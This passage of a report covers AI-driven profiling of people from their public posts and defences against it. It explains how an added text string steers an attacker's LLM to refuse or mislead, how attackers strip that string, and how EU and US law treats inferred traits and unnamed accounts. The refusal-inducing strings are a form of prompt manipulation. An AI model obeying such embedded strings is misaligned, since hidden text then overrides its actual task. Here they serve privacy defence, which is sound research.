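### Making the attacker's model refuse

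*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines two defences. TRACE refines the two-model loop by also marking the words a model attends to most when it infers a trait. RPS keeps the post's wording and adds a short string of text that makes an LLM likely to refuse to profile the writer.

On models whose internals the researchers could access, the combination cut accuracy from around 50% to below 5%. They could not tailor the added string to closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they tested only the rewriting on those. When GPT-4o also did the rewriting, the two models still inferred 24 to 35% of the traits across three datasets. TRACE usually lowered accuracy more than the original loop did, but on one dataset GPT-4o's accuracy was 27% after TRACE and 26% after the loop.

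An attacker can also remove the added string. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o clean up suspicious text first, inference accuracy on posts protected only by the string rose from 0% to 34% for one model and from 2% to 24% for another. The string also hides nothing from a human reader. Posts with the string scored 98% similar in meaning to the originals on an automatic measure, but the study did not ask people whether they would want such a string at the end of every post.

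For models that tend to answer regardless, the researchers designed a string that pushes the guess towards a wrong value. On one such model, the string and the rewriting together cut accuracy from 58% to about 4%. If a trait has only two values, an attacker who recognises the string can reverse the answer, as with the early film-rating defence.

### What platforms can limit

Platforms can require visitors to log in, limit how many profiles they open, and block scraping, the bulk collection of pages by programs. These measures slow outsiders who try to profile many people or search many accounts for a match, so they limit both attribute and identity disclosure. They don't limit what the platform itself can infer or sell.

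Evidence on scraping limits is mostly indirect. The Reddit profiles in the two-model test contained at most about 700 words, and GPT-4 still inferred most of the labelled traits. A limit that lets a visitor read one person's page therefore gives that person little protection. If a site allowed each account to open 100 profiles a day, profiling 10,000 people would take 100 days with one account but only one day with 100 accounts. Strict limits would also shut out researchers, who have relied on scraping to show what sites reveal.

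The evidence on default settings and hidden friend lists is better. The New York study of ages showed that private defaults on Facebook did not prevent fairly accurate estimates, partly because hidden friendships stayed visible on friends' lists. Hiding each friendship on both profiles, as Dey and colleagues wanted, would prevent this, but it would also remove entries from lists that other users had chosen to show. It would not hide friends' posts and photographs.

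### What model providers can refuse

A provider can train its models to refuse requests to identify or profile people. Yan and colleagues write that profiling requests look harmless and do not trigger refusals, but they did not measure how often models refuse. Their experiments suggest that refusals could greatly reduce inference, since accuracy fell almost to zero when the added string made the model refuse. An attacker could switch to an open model, which anyone can run without the provider's rules. When Staab and colleagues compared models as attackers, the open model Llama 3.1 70B gave results close to GPT-4's.

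Another option is to let a model discuss a person but limit how precisely it can state a trait. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026) gave 11 LLMs invented profiles with such limits, and none followed the limits reliably. In 62% of the violations, the model revealed more than the limit allowed without stating the exact value. For instance, it might mention California when the person came from San Francisco and the rule allowed only the country. A filter that searched the answer for "San Francisco" would miss this. The study tested assistants that already had the person's profile, so it doesn't measure how often models agree to infer a trait from posts.

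Broad refusals would also disable some of the best defences. GraphProfiler and the two-model loop both use an LLM's inferences about traits to decide what to remove. A provider could make an exception for people checking their own posts, but it would have to verify that the posts were theirs. For saltmarsh_wren, that could mean telling the provider which account is hers.

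## How the law treats inferred traits and data without names

Suppose a data broker collects saltmarsh_wren's public posts, predicts that she has diabetes, and sells the prediction under her username without learning her name. Her legal protection depends mainly on whether the law covers data about an unnamed person and whether it treats a guess about an illness as seriously as a statement of one.

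### Identifiability in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers only *personal data*, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The article lists names, location data and online identifiers as examples of identifiers. Under recital 26, an explanatory passage, a person is identifiable if somebody is reasonably likely to have the means to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so it protects people from attribute disclosure only if there is also a realistic risk of identity disclosure.

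The leading judgment on data without names is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), case C-413/23 P. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had forced the sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It then invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. The SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each commenter's name with a code that only the SRB could link to the name. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would see their comments.

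Data like these are *pseudonymised*, which means that an organisation has removed the names but somebody still holds the key. The Court found that such data might not be personal for a recipient who cannot undo the protection or identify people in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other data. A means of identification does not count if the law forbids it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The Court rejected the argument of the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU bodies, that pseudonymised data are personal for everyone as long as the key exists.

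The Court also limited how much this helps companies. It held that opinions are necessarily closely linked to the people who express them, so a regulator need not analyse a comment's purpose or effect to show that it relates to its author. Data that are not personal for one organisation can become personal when that organisation passes them to somebody who can identify the people concerned. The SRB's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data applied from the moment it collected the data, whether or not Deloitte could identify those people. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation's definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's.

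*When data relate to us*, from the digital rights network EDRi, concludes more broadly that identifiability depends on what anyone could reasonably do with the data. That seems too strong, because the Court accepted that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

Because the test depends partly on cost and technology, its result can change while the law stays the same. A broker could plausibly argue that paying human investigators $17,000 to find saltmarsh_wren among the 60 candidates is disproportionate, but could hardly say the same of spending $960 on an AI agent. As identification gets cheaper, more unnamed accounts may therefore come under the GDPR, though they also become easier to expose.

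### Sensitive traits that nobody stated

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to *special categories* of data, including data about health, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions. An organisation may process them only with explicit consent or under another specific exception.

In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether special-category data includes traits that a reader has to deduce. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. A partner's name is not inherently sensitive, but it can reveal the person's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing such data counts as processing special-category data, even if readers can learn the sensitive fact only by "comparison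 or deduction".

The Court declined to require a more direct link between data and trait for health or sexual orientation than for political opinions. The wording of Article 9 could suggest such a requirement, because it refers to data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The Court rejected that reading partly because the GDPR itself defines health data as data that reveal information about health. Its formal ruling covers only sexual orientation, but the reasoning applies equally to an inferred illness.

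In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court later held that the prohibition in Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it held that a customer's online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying them for someone else. By similar reasoning, a broker could not avoid Article 9 by arguing that saltmarsh_wren might have bought her glucose monitor for her father.

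It is unclear how weak a clue can be and still count as special-category data. Kosinski and colleagues' model predicted sexual orientation largely from Likes for popular pages. If every such Like counts, most of what a social media site stores would need explicit consent. If only strong clues count, a company could collect hundreds of weak ones and combine them later. Article 9 could instead apply at the moment somebody predicts the trait, but that is hard to reconcile with the ruling that a company's aim does not matter.

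The EU's AI Act adds little here. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) has banned systems that use a person's biometric data, such as an image of their face, to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover predictions from text, Likes or friendships, or inferences about health.

### The Digital Omnibus in late 2026

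In November 2025, both definitions seemed likely to become narrower because the European Commission was preparing the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. According to *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, excluding inferred traits. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a research body, gave the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones and infers a health condition from one employee's regular lunchtime visits to a clinic. Under the draft, the company could have kept that inference on file for decisions about promotion.

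Brandstätter (2025) reports in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* that the Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal on 19 November. The Commission did propose to amend the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else could. Nor would it become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

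IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, argues that none of this wording is new because it reflects the Court's case law. But in *Digital Omnibus*, a statement of February 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they said went beyond the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. The regulators seem to be right about later recipients, because the Court held in the SRB case that data can be personal, indirectly, for an organisation that makes them available to someone who can identify the person. This is particularly important for brokers, whose business is passing data on.

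National governments sided with the regulators on the definition of personal data. The Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. A Council working paper describes a new Article 29a, which would move part of recital 26 into the binding text and ask the EDPB for an opinion on pseudonymisation.

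However, Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the definition only appears unchanged, because the pseudonymisation rules are meant to make it easier to train AI. The Council would also let companies with a "legitimate interest" train AI on personal data that has not been pseudonymised, although people could object.

None of this is law yet. In June 2026, two European Parliament committees published a joint draft report that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can begin. The current definitions apply until those negotiations finish. Parliament's vote of 16 June 2026 was on a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus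 on AI.

### Inferences under American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but not a broker who reads public posts. Most of the relevant rules come from the states.

California law addresses inferred traits and data without names more explicitly than the GDPR does. Under section 1798.140 of the state's Civil Code, personal information includes anything that a business could reasonably link, directly or indirectly, with a particular consumer or household. The examples include aliases, account names, and inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's characteristics, predispositions or behaviour.

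In Opinion 20-303 (2022), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that people have a right to see, on request, the inferences a business holds about them, including those it generated itself. The business may keep its algorithm secret. Bonta added that the right covers inferences drawn from public records, even though the business need not disclose the records.

The main limit is an exclusion for publicly available information. When Bonta wrote his opinion, the exclusion covered only government records. Since 2023 it has also covered anything a business reasonably believes a consumer has lawfully made available to the general public, which would include most public posts. Under Bonta's reasoning, a guess based on such posts would probably still be personal information, because the consumer published the posts but not the guess. But courts do not have to follow an attorney general's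 opinion, and a broker could argue that the legislature meant to leave such material unregulated.

Other states focus on sensitive inferences:

- Colorado's privacy rules define a "sensitive data inference" and generally require consent before a company makes one about someone's health, religion or sexual orientation.
- Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) covers health information that a company derives from non-health data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to infer it and a signed authorisation to sell it, and individuals can sue.
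- Virginia requires consent for data revealing a health *diagnosis*, so a company might argue that a prediction is not a diagnosis.

All three states exclude publicly available information too. A state that removed this exclusion would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed. The Court treated creating and sharing information as speech.

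The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair business practices. In 2024 it accused the broker Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling sensitive inferences about people's health, politics and religion. Gravy had drawn these inferences from phone location data rather than public posts.

### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law gives people too little control over what companies conclude about them. Rights to see, correct and delete data work best for facts that people supplied. In *YS and Others* (C-141/12, 2014), for example, the Court of Justice held that applicants for residence permits had a right to the personal facts in their files but not to the legal analysis of their cases.

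Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage a reputation and are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. A company would first have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and that the data and methods are reliable. The person could then challenge the result. An insurer that wanted to raise saltmarsh_wren's premium because of her review would have to justify using product reviews to set prices and show how often its guesses are right.

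A duty to prove reliability might lead a company to collect more medical data, because it can test a diabetes predictor only if it knows who has diabetes. Reliability is also a poor measure of harm, as an accurate prediction may expose more than a wrong one. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal partly avoids this problem, since it would require even a perfect predictor to have an acceptable basis and purpose. But regulators would then have to decide what is acceptable, and people disagree widely about that.

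Others object on grounds of free speech. The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in 2000 that many privacy rules amount to a right to stop people from speaking about you. A right to contest other people's conclusions goes further. The objection is serious if the right covers journalists or neighbours, but much less serious if it covers only an insurer's prices. Companies can also claim that their methods are trade secrets, an obstacle that Wachter and Mittelstadt themselves discuss.

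The Court has since filled part of the gap. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), it held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily. The GDPR restricts such decisions and lets people contest them. A new right would therefore add the most protection where a company uses an inference for something less formal, such as choosing which adverts to show.

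### The broker and the unnamed account

The table applies these rules to the broker's prediction about saltmarsh_wren, depending on where she lives.

| | European Union | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover her without her name? | Probably, if the broker or its customer could identify her at a reasonable cost. | Probably, since account names are among the listed identifiers. | Yes, if the broker could reasonably link the data to her. |
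| Is the guess about diabetes sensitive? | Almost certainly. | Probably. | Yes, the law names inferred health data. |
| Does it matter that her posts are public? | Not much. | The posts lose protection, but the guess probably does not. | The posts lose protection. The guess may not. |
| What must the broker do? | Get her explicit consent or find another exception. | Show her the guess on request, and stop selling it if she opts out. | Get her consent to infer it and a signed authorisation to sell it. |

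The rules in the table apply when the broker uses the general pattern to predict something about her, but the pattern itself is not personal data under any of them.

In the EU, the broker's best defence would be Article 9(2)(e), an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The Court read this exception narrowly in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024). Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and the Court held that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation for personalised adverts. The broker has a weaker case than Meta, because she published a product review and some complaints about a ferry but never mentioned her condition.

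The broker could have a better chance of arguing that the woman behind the account is not identifiable. But Recital 26 lists "singling out" as a means of identification, and the broker has singled out one account among millions. It is still unsettled whether that is enough when neither the broker nor its customers have any realistic way to find her.

These rights are hard to enforce because she probably doesn't know the prediction exists. The GDPR requires the broker to inform her, which it could do by messaging her account, but the broker might claim that contacting everyone in its database would take disproportionate effort. If she did ask for her data and the broker could not identify her, Article 11 would let it refuse until she provided more information. Sending the request from her account might be enough, and would not reveal her name.

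California residents can use a central system to ask all registered data brokers to delete their data. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check it at least every 45 days. The system matches people by details such as name, email address and telephone number, so a broker that holds only a username may find no match.

The law offers even less protection against private individuals. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, and California's privacy act covers only businesses, most of them large or heavily involved in trading data. If saltmarsh_wren's former husband recognises her account, infers that she has diabetes and keeps the conclusion to himself, he breaks neither law. If he posts it on a public website, the GDPR exemption no longer applies, as the Court held in *Lindqvist* (C-101/01, 2003), but his conclusion is already public by then.
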